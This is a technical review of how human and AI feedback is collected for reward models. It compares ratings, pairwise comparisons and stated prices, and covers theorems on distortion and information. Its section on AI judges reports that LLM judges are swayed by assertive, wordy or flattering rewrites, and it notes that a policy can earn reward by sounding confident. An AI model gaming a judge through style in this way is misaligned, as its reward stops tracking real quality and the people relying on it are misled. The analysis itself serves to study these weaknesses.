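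They solve this by adding absolute judgements, two yes-or-no labels that record whether a response clears a lower and a higher bar for quality. Suppose a response clears the lower bar 84% of the time and the higher bar 50% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian, the response's average utility lies at the higher bar, and the standard deviation of the noise equals the distance between the bars. That distance is a common unit across prompts only if each bar represents the same quality on every prompt, so the method relies on part of the common-scale assumption.

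### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose to collect the missing magnitudes by asking labellers how much they would pay for the better answer. The pairs of answers came from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, reported that stating a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. A second theorem shows that if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and the prices equal the true differences in utility, fitting a reward to the prices and maximising its average always gives the most preferred feasible model.

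To test the labels, the researchers trained one model on prices and used DPO to train another on plain comparisons. They then used both to predict prices on held-out pairs. The price-trained model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the prices were only noise, or if Bradley–Terry training already captured the magnitudes.

That inference is doubtful. The test scores both models against stated prices, but only one of them was trained on prices. Also, a model trained with squared error learns to predict modest gaps when it is unsure, while DPO keeps widening them. The price-trained model could therefore have the lower squared error even if the prices were pure noise. The correlation between predicted and stated prices would be a fairer measure.

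They also cite the fact that the prices do not follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence because in that model the noise in each choice is logistic, but utility gaps can have any distribution across a dataset.

A smaller experiment is more informative because it tested the methods against labellers' overall preferences rather than prices. Labellers gave comparisons and prices on three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counted as successes for both. Prices helped, although comparisons alone usually identified the preferred model. The researchers had piloted several versions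 of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

One simulation replaced human labellers with a reward model that reported exact differences in reward. Training on these differences gave a mean reward 50% higher than DPO did. People can't report magnitudes so precisely, so the simulation shows how much perfect labels would help.

Finally, they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the human labels:

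| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as an AI judge rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

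As the theory predicts, there are gains on important pairs and losses on stylistic ones. But on held-out pairs both models do little better than chance, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results also vary greatly with the strength of the drift penalty. With a weaker penalty, the price-trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the other model 50%; with a stronger penalty, both fell to 34%. The price-trained model never did worse overall, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. On benchmarks with objectively correct answers, such as MMLU, the two were nearly equal.

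The second theorem also depends on assumptions about the prices, including that utility is linear in money. This is reasonable when the sums are small compared with the labeller's income, as they would be for better phrasing, but less so for an error that could seriously damage someone's health.

Another is that people would really pay what they say. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which participants talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers told participants that they would pick one assistant at random and sell access at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much for it. A bid can't change the price, so participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. The bids also value a whole assistant, which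 is closer to a preference over models, but they don't show which answers to improve.

The normalisation is harder to defend. The researchers divided each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation to put all the prices on one scale, reasoning that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing. That is true only if the same constant applies to the whole reward, but each labeller priced different pairs, so different prompts get different constants. If one labeller saw mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, dividing by the standard deviation would make the two sets look equally important. The problem is much smaller if the pairs were assigned at random.

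The prices also may not reflect the developer's preferences, which are what the theorem is about. Labellers stated what they themselves would pay, and a student with no medical problem may not pay much for a correct diagnosis. Labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a separate set of pairs that several of them judged.

### When users differ

The same difficulty arises on a single prompt when users want different things and the aim is to maximise their average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, even with only two responses, comparisons can fail to show which is better on average. The logistic curve flattens out, so a user who cares ten times as much about the outcome does not choose their preferred response ten times as reliably. Populations with different average utilities can therefore produce the same win rates.

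In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this can reduce average utility. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility may be only half of the best achievable. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility.

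If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about the strength of a preference.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Let β = 5, and suppose that 20% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses response a 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons split evenly. The average utility is 0.2 for a and 0.08 for any other response, but nothing in the data shows which response is a.

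Some methods do much worse than the bound. Without a limit on drift, standard RLHF settles on the response with the highest overall win rate, and its distortion can grow at least in proportion to β. Adding a limit on drift can make the distortion grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that has three responses. Most users love c, like a slightly and don't value b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Comparisons with c dominate the data, and the minority makes b beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. Because the drift limit rules out moving to c, training settles on b, which hardly anyone wants. DPO has the same problem in their analysis.

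Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It doesn't fit a reward, but looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the bound above, for any drift limit and any way of sampling the pairs, so no method limited to one comparison per user can guarantee lower distortion.

A developer who knows something about each user can do better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a method that achieves the same bound for many overlapping groups of users at once. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the drift limit allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings, which they treated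 as cardinal. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Asking each user for slightly more feedback also helps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reviews results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also be enough.

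### What comparisons do recover

With unlimited data, comparisons reveal how often each response beats every other response labellers compared it with. Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can guarantee a perfect Bradley–Terry fit by drawing the winning and losing responses to each prompt independently, for example from a strong and a weak language model. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response that is eight times as common among winners gets a score of about 2.1 regardless of its value, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores measure value.

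Comparative feedback can recover the order of items under much weaker assumptions. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies people who repeatedly rank the same items with some noise. Its algorithm finds a ranking that, with high probability, misplaces only items whose utilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The algorithm needs an upper limit on the variance of the noise and a general condition on its shape, which Gaussian and logistic noise both meet. It does not need the exact distribution. Halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many rankings.

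Order alone can also be enough to raise average reward if the distribution of rewards is known. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so knowing that a response ranks first among 100 indicates roughly how good it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this idea in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to calculate how much average reward a policy can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log M if the policy can move far enough from its starting point, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The rate is the same whether the labels are noisy or perfectly consistent. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which used a large reward model in place of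 human labellers.

Their model assumes that all rewards come from the same normal distribution, so the step from an average answer to a very good one is worth about the same on every prompt. The medical example violates this assumption, since the best answer to the medical prompt is worth 100 more than the alternative, while the best answer to each of the other prompts is worth only 0.2 more.

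## Are ratings or comparisons the more reliable source?

With unlimited data, ratings and comparisons would differonly in what they can reveal in principle, but with a limited budget, the amount of error in each judgement also matters. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people made them more consistently than ratings, and much later work assumes the same. The experiments behind this assumption show a smaller advantage for comparisons than its popularity suggests, and some evidence favours ratings.

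### Seven experiments with crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 subjects, randomly split between two versions of a task. In one version, subjects gave a number for each item, such as the distance in miles between two cities. In the other, subjects saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought was larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, so that someone who answered 900 miles and then 700 miles counted as choosing the first distance. Two equal answers counted as half an error.

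Five of the tasks had true answers. For the other two, which asked about advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results, "error" means how often subjects disagreed with each other. The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
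|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The 2014 version reported a wide gap on distances, 17% against 46%, and had comparisons slightly ahead on taglines, 29% against 31%. In the revision, the gap on distances fell to three points and ratings were ahead on taglines.

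Comparisons still had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. Their advantage was clearest for circles and sounds, where people judge a physical quantity by eye or ear. Judging an AI system's answer is most like judging taglines or search results, but the evidence is weakest for those two tasks. Ratings did better by two points on one and worse by four on the other, and disagreement is a poor measure of error when people's tastes differ.

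The times may also be misleading because they cover whole tasks. The comparison version showed the same questions in pairs, so it may have required fewer answers.

### Why ratings don't already contain the comparisons

Subtracting one rating from another gives a comparison, but the ratings cannot be recovered from that comparison. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on data can add information about the quantity behind them. So no method that uses only the converted comparisons can beat the best method that uses the ratings themselves. This argument covers only comparisons computed from ratings, so it does not show that ratings are always at least as good.

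The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons that someone computes from ratings. A person who compares two items directly produces new data with new errors. If people compared by privately rating both items and picking the higher one, their direct comparisons should contain about as many errors as converted ratings. In most of the seven tasks they contained fewer, and Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by rating first. (Rounding may explain part of the gap, since subjects who answer in round numbers create ties.)

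### How much one judgement reveals

Ratings may be the more reliable source even if comparisons have a lower error rate, because ratings show the size of a difference as well as its direction, while comparisons show only the direction. Fisher information provides a common measure for the two, namely how precisely a judgement lets us estimate an unknown quantity. If n independent judgements each carry information I, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(nI).

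Suppose each rating equals the item's latent utility plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The difference between two ratings then has variance 2, so the two ratings together carry 1/2 = 0.5 about the gap in utility, whatever its size. Suppose also that a person who compares the items perceives the gap g with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and reports only its sign. That comparison carries

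I(g) = φ(g)² / [Φ(g) · (1 − Φ(g))]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution function.

| Gap in units of noise | Chance of choosing the better item | Information from one comparison | Information from two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 0.5 |

Comparisons are the better source for items of similar quality, up to a gap of about 0.8 noise units. When the gap is three noise units, the outcome of a comparison is almost certain in advance, so it takes about 34 comparisons to learn as much about the size of the gap as from two ratings. It is fair to weigh one comparison against two ratings when there are many items, because a rating of A helps to place A relative to every other item.

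The example gives both formats the same noise, which favors comparisons. If people compared two items by privately rating each one, the noise in a comparison would be √2 ≈ 1.41 times the noise in a rating. At a gap of zero, the comparison would then carry 0.32 of information, less than the ratings' 0.5, as the data-processing inequality requires. For nearly equal items, the two formats are equally informative when the comparison noise is about 1.13 times the rating noise.

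The crowd experiments do not show which side of that point people are on. The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, states that the lower error rates imply only that comparison noise is less than √2 times rating noise. If comparison noise is 1.3 times rating noise, direct comparisons contain fewer errors than ratings converted to comparisons but still carry less information than the original ratings.

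### The general bounds

Shah and colleagues prove a more general result about estimating the utilities of d items from n judgements. Write σc for the standard deviation of the noise in a rating and σ for that in a comparison, and suppose that no utility lies further than B from the average. They ask for the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. If the n ratings are spread evenly over the items, the minimax squared error per item is

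σc² · d/n

and if the n comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between

b₁ · σ² · d/n and b₂ · σ² · d/n

The factors b₁ and b₂ depend only on the ratio of B to σ. Adding judgements therefore improves both formats at the same rate, and adding items makes both harder at the same rate. Large projects don't favour ratings, even though each rating is a full number. The choice between the formats depends on their two noise levels and the range of utilities.

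The range matters because comparisons give very little information about large gaps, so their worst-case error grows without limit as B grows. Ratings don't have this problem in this model because their noise is the same everywhere on the scale.

The theorem is much too loose to be a rule for choosing a format. In the 2014 version, Shah and colleagues give explicit factors, b₁ = 0.0008κ and b₂ = 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ)). If B equals σ, these are about 0.00002 and 10,000, and the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if ratings are about 100 times as noisy. For practical use, they recommend running a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise. That works for distances between cities, but not for deciding which of two poems is better, because there is no known answer to check against.

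With comparisons, unlike ratings, the error also depends on which pairs of items are compared. If workers compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, errors accumulate along the chain and the worst-case error per item grows at least as fast as d²/n instead of d/n. The same is true if a single comparison links two large groups of items. Comparing every item with one fixed reference item achieves the best rate, up to a constant factor. Shah and colleagues conjectured a formula for how the error depends on the choice of pairs, and Lee and Courtade have since proved one direction of it in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

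The team also tested the models on real answers by fitting utilities to the responses of five workers at a time. On spelling, where the two formats had similar error rates, their squared errors were effectively tied (0.350 for ratings and 0.358 for comparisons). Comparisons had lower squared errors on sounds (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330), and recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

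The distance result may be unsound, because the correction to the raw error rates may never have been applied to this test. The later versions repeat the 2014 figures for it, including a rank correlation of only 0.085 between the order from ratings and the true order. The measure is Kendall's tau, which equals one minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order. An error rate of 46% would therefore give a correlation of about 0.08, while the corrected rate of 20% would give about 0.6.

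### Distorted ratings

So far the ratings have been noisy but right on average. Real raters may also stretch or squeeze the scale. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) suppose that an answer with true reward r gets an average rating of h(r), where h is an increasing function. In their main example, rewards run from 0 to 1 and h(r) = r², so answers worth 0.9 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.01.

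This is the weak assumption, under which ratings put answers in the right order but lack the evenly spaced steps that averaging requires. Ji and colleagues let the policy choose freely on each prompt, so the order is enough to identify the best answers, but the distortion slows learning. The standard algorithm averages each answer's ratings, subtracts a safety margin proportional to 1/√n, and picks the answer with the highest result. An answer worth r has an average rating of r², so if r is below roughly n^(−1/4), its average rating is smaller than the margin and the algorithm treats the answer as worthless.

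The regret, meaning the average reward lost by not using the best policy, can therefore shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), even if the data cover every answer equally. At that rate, halving the regret takes 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true reward, the regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). At that rate, halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

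Ratings can fail altogether if the data cover the best answers but include very few ratings of some other answers. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the algorithm loses a fixed amount of reward however much data it gets. The noise in their model produces extreme ratings more often than Gaussian noise does, so a poor answer with only a few ratings can get a very high average. A larger safety margin fixes this, but setting it requires knowing the shape of the noise.

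These results favour comparisons largely because of what they assume. The ratings reflect a distorted reward and the comparisons reflect the true one. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons with the same distortion, where people choose between A and B according to h(r(A)) − h(r(B)). For a choice between two answers, with well-behaved noise of variance at most σ², they prove that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25 · σ²

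Average ratings lie between 0 and 1 here. Even if the noise has a standard deviation of half the scale, σ² is 0.25 and ratings need less than a sixteenth as much data as comparisons, so comparisons lose their advantage.

From this and the practical success of comparisons, Ji and colleagues infer that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings. That may be true, but the theorems don't test it, and comparisons could have succeeded for other reasons, such as being the format that most teams tried. The guarantee for comparisons also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt-answer combinations. For ten prompts with ten possible answers each and rewards up to 1, this factor is about 22,000, so the better rate may not help at realistic sample sizes.

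Distortion does more harm when training has to trade off performance on one prompt against performance on another, because uneven steps in the rating scale can then lead it to favor the worse of two policies. Collecting more ratings does not correct this, and comparisons with the same distortion would have the same problem.

### Evidence in favour of ratings

In 2018, before RLHF was applied to large language models, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler's *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* compared ratings with pairwise comparisons, examining both the human judgements and the systems trained on them. Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations from German to English on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to test whether each person judged them consistently.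 The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
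| Strength of correlation between the reward model and translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Translation score after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing, though the difference was not statistically significant. Between people, the formats were equal until the researchers standardised the ratings, which means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This removes the habits of harsh and generous raters, and comparisons offer nothing similar to correct. Ratings also produced the better reward model and the better translation system. (The translation score is BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation.)

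The study is small, and both reward models were poor. The ratings group also supplied two judgements for every one from the comparison group, since each pair contains two translations. Still, the study contradicts the idea that comparisons are always the safer choice. In an earlier project at an online shop, a translation system gained little from 148,000 ratings that users gave to product titles on a five-star scale. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that these users rated carelessly, and passing shoppers are a very different source from the study's attentive students, who used a five-point scale.

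Low agreement between raters matters less when many people rate each item. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single person's rating of a language learner's speech had a reliability of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average over all raters reached 0.98. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share.

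### What a rating reveals when nobody knows the scale

Ratings can carry information beyond their order, even when every rater uses the scale in an unknown way. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores, and they let an adversary choose the reviewers' scales.

In the simplest case, two items are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there is no ranking to use, and a method that ignores the scores can only guess which item is better. Suppose A is better than B, and the generous reviewer would give A 0.9 and B 0.8, while the harsh one would give A 0.4 and B 0.2. If the generous reviewer gets A, the scores are 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and choosing the item with the higher score is correct. If the generous reviewer gets B, the scores are 0.4 for A and 0.8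 for B, and the same rule picks the worse item.

But the gap is 0.7 in the case where the higher score is right and 0.4 in the case where it is wrong. The right case always has the larger gap, whatever the scales, because each reviewer scores A above B. Wang and Shah therefore trust the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap x between the scores, for example

½ · (1 + x/(1 + x))

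This method gives the right answer 71% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or about 53% overall. The paper proves that the method beats guessing for every possible pair of scales, and that no method without a random element can do so. It also extends the method to several reviewers per item and to full rankings.

So ratings contain information beyond order even under the weakest assumption about them. The gain is small in this example, and one accurate comparison by a reviewer who saw both items would have settled the question. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may not match their own rankings. They are writing about peer review, which is closer to careful expert labelling of AI outputs than to most RLHF data.

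*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) points the other way. It studies yes-or-no ratings such as likes. In its model, all users agree on the order of the items and make no mistakes, but each user approves every item above a private threshold. A user's ratings can separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between them. When two items are close in quality, few users have such a threshold, and the system can't identify those users in advance.

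Ranking n items nearly perfectly from ratings provably takes on the order of n² users, while sorting them by comparisons takes on the order of n log n judgements. For 100 items, that is roughly 10,000 users against several hundred comparisons, ignoring constant factors. A perfect ranking from ratings takes an infinite expected number of users, because the two closest items can be arbitrarily close together. Comparisons avoid this problem because, in this model, any user can order any two items.

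Ratings do even worse if the thresholds between rating levels are in the wrong place. If most answers are good and most raters approve of anything passable, the ratings hardly distinguish the good answers, which are the ones a developer of a strong model needs to tell apart. However, this analysis assumes that comparisons contain no errors, so it overstates their reliability when items are close in quality. It also measures success by a complete ranking, but a reward model needs to identify when one answer is much better than another, and misordering two nearly equal answers matters very little.

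### AI judges

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, mainly because they cost less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that human experts would need 100 days and about $82,000 to repeat its 19,500 judgements. An AI judge can score answers or choose between them, and the format affects the mistakes it makes.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families when used as judges. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and recorded which answer each model preferred. Then they rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, and had the models judge again. The rewriting reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the models chose between the two answers,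 and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

A second test used pairs of answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. When they scored each answer separately, the scores were identical for 85–93% of the pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie, the correct result, only 2–7% of the time and tended to pick the more assertive or wordy answer. This is probably because a side-by-side view draws attention to differences, and equally good answers differ only in style. A policy trained on such choices can earn reward by sounding confident.

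Scores have a low reversal rate partly because they often fail to distinguish between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse its preference, but it would be useless. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures this problem on 7,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 as the judge. Even on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs when it scored them separately. When the scores differed, they agreed with the reference preference about 75% of the time, but agreement across all pairs drops to about 60% if each tie counts as half correct. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it almost always preferred one, and its choices recovered much of the information lost in the ties.

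These findings are consistent if direct comparison makes an AI judge more sensitive to every difference between answers, relevant or not. Comparison would then help when answers differ in quality and hurt when they differ mainly in style. As training removes the policy's obvious errors, more of the remaining differences are stylistic.

A judge comparing two answers may also favour whichever comes first, which cannot happen when each answer is scored separately. The usual check is to ask twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of judgements. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) counts contradictory replies as a tie, which brings back some of the ties that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

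Direct scores sometimes beat comparisons even on accuracy. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that a language model's direct scores ranked one way and Bradley–Terry scores from human comparisons ranked the other. Four new annotators judged the pairs blind and, excluding ties, agreed with the language model in all but one case. However, the direct scores came from a machine and the comparisons from people, so the format may not explain the result.

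The rating scale may matter as much as the choice between ratings and comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues used a seven-point scale and the GPT-5 test used a 101-point scale, and *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that researchers rarely vary the numerical scale as a separate factor. A finding that scores are robust or coarse may hold only for the scale on which it was tested.

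## Should ratings be converted into comparisons or graded categories?

The simplest way to combine ratings and comparisons is to convert one into the format of the other, so that one loss covers all the data. A developer can pair up the rated answers, record which answer in each pair got more stars, and train on everything as comparisons. The developer then doesn't have to choose a weight λ between two losses or reconcile a reward scale measured in stars with one measured in units of choice noise.

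Conversion has a price. Going from ratings to comparisons throws information away, and going from words such as "slightly better" to numbers adds an assumption about how far apart the labels are. (A joint likelihood, the main alternative, keeps both formats and models how people produce each.)

### Fitting differences between ratings

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways of fitting a reward model to the same ratings. Value regression fits each rating by squared error. Value-difference regression fits the difference between two ratings of responses to the same prompt:

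difference loss = average of [(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) − (s − s′)]²

Here f is the reward model, and s and s′ are the ratings of responses y and y′. Lee and colleagues assume that a rating has three parts:

s = f\*(x, y) + b(x) + e

The function f\* is one that the reward model can represent, e is noise, and b(x) is an offset shared by every response to prompt x. Raters might mark everything down on a prompt they find distasteful, for example. Subtracting one rating from another gives

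s − s′ = [f\*(x, y) + b(x) + e] − [f\*(x, y′) + b(x) + e′] = f\*(x, y) − f\*(x, y′) + (e − e′)

The offset cancels, whatever its size. Training loses nothing useful, since a prompt-only constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

Leaving the offset in can lead training to choose a reward model that ranks answers wrongly. Suppose answers A and B have ratings of 10 and 9, and one candidate reward model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 2 and 3. The first model has the right gap, but its squared errors are 81 and 81, against 64 and 36 for the second. Value regression therefore picks the second model, which scores the worse answer higher. Difference regression picks the first, whose error on the gap is zero.

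Subtracting one rating from another cancels only an offset that both ratings share. If a harsh rater scored A and a generous one scored B, the result still includes their difference in harshness, so it is better to pair ratings from the same person where possible. Subtraction also doesn't correct for raters who use a wider or narrower range of the scale on some prompts.

### What differencing gains and loses

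Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods when the reward model is one of M candidate functions. There are Nₓ prompts with several rated responses each, and N ratings in total. F is the largest score a candidate can give, R is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Without the constant factors on the shrinking terms, the bounds on squared error are

value regression: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

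difference regression: [F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(M/δ)

Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The error includes only mistakes about differences within a prompt, since only those differences affect the policy.

The term ε is the smallest average squared error that any candidate has against the true mean ratings. It can come entirely from the offset, and more data doesn't shrink it. The bound for difference regression has no such term, and it divides F·R by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so with eight responses per prompt that term is eight times smaller. Both bounds keep F²/Nₓ, because more ratings on the same prompts don't show how the model will do on new ones. A larger upper bound alone doesn't prove that a method is worse, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case where value regression keeps losing a fixed amount of reward as the data grow, while difference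 regression almost surely finds the best policy.

When the reward model is a weighted sum of known features, neither regression on the ratings themselves nor regression on their differences is always better. Suppose the true reward is θ times a feature that equals 1 for ordinary answers and 2 for excellent ones, and 2% of answers are excellent. If the ratings have no offset, every rating provides information about θ. The difference in reward between an excellent and an ordinary answer is also θ, but only about 4% of random pairs contain one of each. In the other 96%, the true difference is zero whatever θ is, so difference regression gets no information from them. Difference regression removes bias, the error that remains with unlimited data, but it can add variance, the error due to chance in a limited sample.

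This trade-off appeared in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. With no offset, value regression did better than difference regression in all eight simulated problems, at every setting that produced any informative pairs. When such pairs were rare, difference regression did better once the offset was large enough.

Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on a language model's responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained simple linear scorers on ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, difference regression chose significantly better responses for all three sources of ratings. With 512, it lost 10%, 13% and 24% less reward than value regression. Human datasets such as InstructGPT's have far fewer responses per prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons also have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt, so their scores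 may contain larger offsets than people's ratings do. It is still unknown whether the offset model describes human ratings of language models.

### Keeping only the winner

Difference regression still treats ratings as cardinal, because it gives the step from 1 to 2 the same value as the step from 4 to 5. Recording only which response was rated higher removes that assumption, but it discards the size of the gap and, usually, pairs with equal ratings.

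Converting ratings into comparisons can preserve or discard disagreement between raters, depending on how the developer makes the pairs. Suppose ten people rate both responses, seven of them rate A higher, and A has the higher average. Converting each person's ratings into a comparison produces seven wins for A and three for B, which provide Bradley–Terry training with some information about the size of the gap between the responses. Averaging the ratings first produces a single win for A and discards the disagreement. Doing this throughout a dataset leaves less of the choice noise that makes Bradley–Terry scores cardinal.

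Experiments have not settled whether converting ratings into pairs works better than using the original numbers. Lee and colleagues cite work on speech quality in which pairs gave a more accurate ordering than scores, and ranking experiments in which either could do better depending on the type of model. In theory, pairing helps when prompts or raters shift whole groups of ratings and hurts when the absolute level of the ratings was accurate and informative, which may explain why results differ.

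### From ratings to ordered classes

Researchers can also treat a rating of a single item as a category instead of a number. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people watch individual clips of a simulated robot and sort them into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". One advantage is that a rater can call two clips bad, whereas a comparison shows only which one is better.

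The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, and the method rescales the predictions so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. If G is a clip's rescaled total, the probability of class i is proportional to

exp(−k · (G − Bᵢ) · (G − Bᵢ₊₁))

Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and k sets how consistent the rater is. With three classes of equal width and k = 10, a clip at 0.5 has a probability of about 20% for the bottom class, 60% for the middle and 20% for the top. A clip at 0.9 has a probability of about 82% for the top class and 17% for the middle. Training maximises the probability of the classes people chose.

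The classes need not have equal widths. White and colleagues set the boundaries so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the rater did. If a rater called two clips bad, five ok and three good, the boundaries fall after the second and seventh clips, counting up from the lowest predicted reward. This adjusts for raters who give top marks freely or sparingly. But the spacing between classes then comes from the model's predictions, so the ratings provide no independent check on it.

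In simulations, the best number of rating classes depended on the task. On a walking task, more classes helped, and five or six did better than comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes did better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. The simulated ratings used evenly spaced class boundaries, which White and colleagues suspect caused the decline. Human participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

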